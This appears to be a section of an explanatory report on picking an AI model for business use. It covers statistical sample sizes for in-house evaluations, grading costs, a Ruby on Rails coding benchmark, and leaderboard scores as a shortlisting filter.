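Companies can't rely on the makers' comparisons to choose a model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had tested its model against the other's, because both models were new. OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere, while Artificial Analysis put Fable first on its two main indexes. The article concluded that the better choice depended on the task.

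The travel company can settle the question by testing the candidate models on its own past refund requests. It would need to decide in advance what counts as success, hide the models' names from the graders, and use the same instructions, documents and effort settings it plans to use with customers. It should include some requests that the policy doesn't cover, to check whether the models' answers make that clear.

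The number of requests depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. If the two models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is

tasks per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of showing a difference when the models are equally good. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 tasks.

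| Success rates to tell apart | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 |
| 80% and 90% | About 200 |
| 85% and 90% | About 680 |
| 88% and 90% | About 3,800 |

Many informal trials are much smaller. If the company tried 20 requests, the 80% model would tie with or beat the 90% model about a quarter of the time. Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number needed to tell them apart. If the better model failed only on requests that the other also failed, about 80 requests would be enough.

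Grading the answers usually costs more than running the models. At five cents a task, 200 requests cost $10 per model, but grading the 400 answers from two models at five minutes each takes an employee 33 hours.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran a test of this kind for developers who use Ruby on Rails, a system for building websites. They gave 17 models 21 programming tasks, with 63 runs per model, and recorded success, cost and time.

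| Model | Successful runs | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

The test did not show which of the three models succeeds most often, and 21 tasks are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Repeated runs show whether a model is consistent, but the same number of different tasks would reveal more about how it handles new ones. The models clearly differed in cost. Fable 5.1 did the work for about half the price of Fable 5, which is reason enough to choose it if the two succeed equally often.

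Even a good test can miss rare failures. If a model makes no serious errors in 200 test requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 150 serious errors a day. The company would therefore need to keep checking the model's work after choosing it, and to run separate security tests.

### Rank as a first filter

No company can test every model this way. Text Arena listed 422 models in mid-November, and testing each on 200 tasks would produce 84,400 answers to grade. Rank can shorten this list quickly and for free, which is the best argument for using it. Arena scores agree well with capability indexes when the gaps between models are large, so a model hundreds of points behind the leader is unlikely to be the best choice for difficult work.

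A score cutoff makes a better filter than a rank cutoff. On 18 November, the top ten models came from three companies and none had downloadable weights, so a company that had to run the model on its own servers would have had no candidates. Keeping every model within 50 points of the leader would have left 35 models from eight companies, including several models with downloadable weights. The leader should win no more than 57% of its battles against any of them. The buyer could then remove models that break a fixed requirement, such as a price limit or a ban on Chinese models, and test the few that remain.

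Arena rank works best as a filter when the job resembles what Arena's voters do, such as drafting letters or answering general questions. The WebDev ranking is a better starting point for programming, and Agent Arena is a better one for work with tools.

Shortlisting by rank fails when it removes the right model before anyone has tested it. A company that considered only the top ten on 22 November would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra, which was the most consistent model in Kelly and colleagues' test and came first on the professional tasks that Kan and colleagues used. For routine work, even the 50-point limit can be too strict. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models to summarize a quarter of a million support cases and calls a day, yet the limit would have removed every open-license model from Alibaba.
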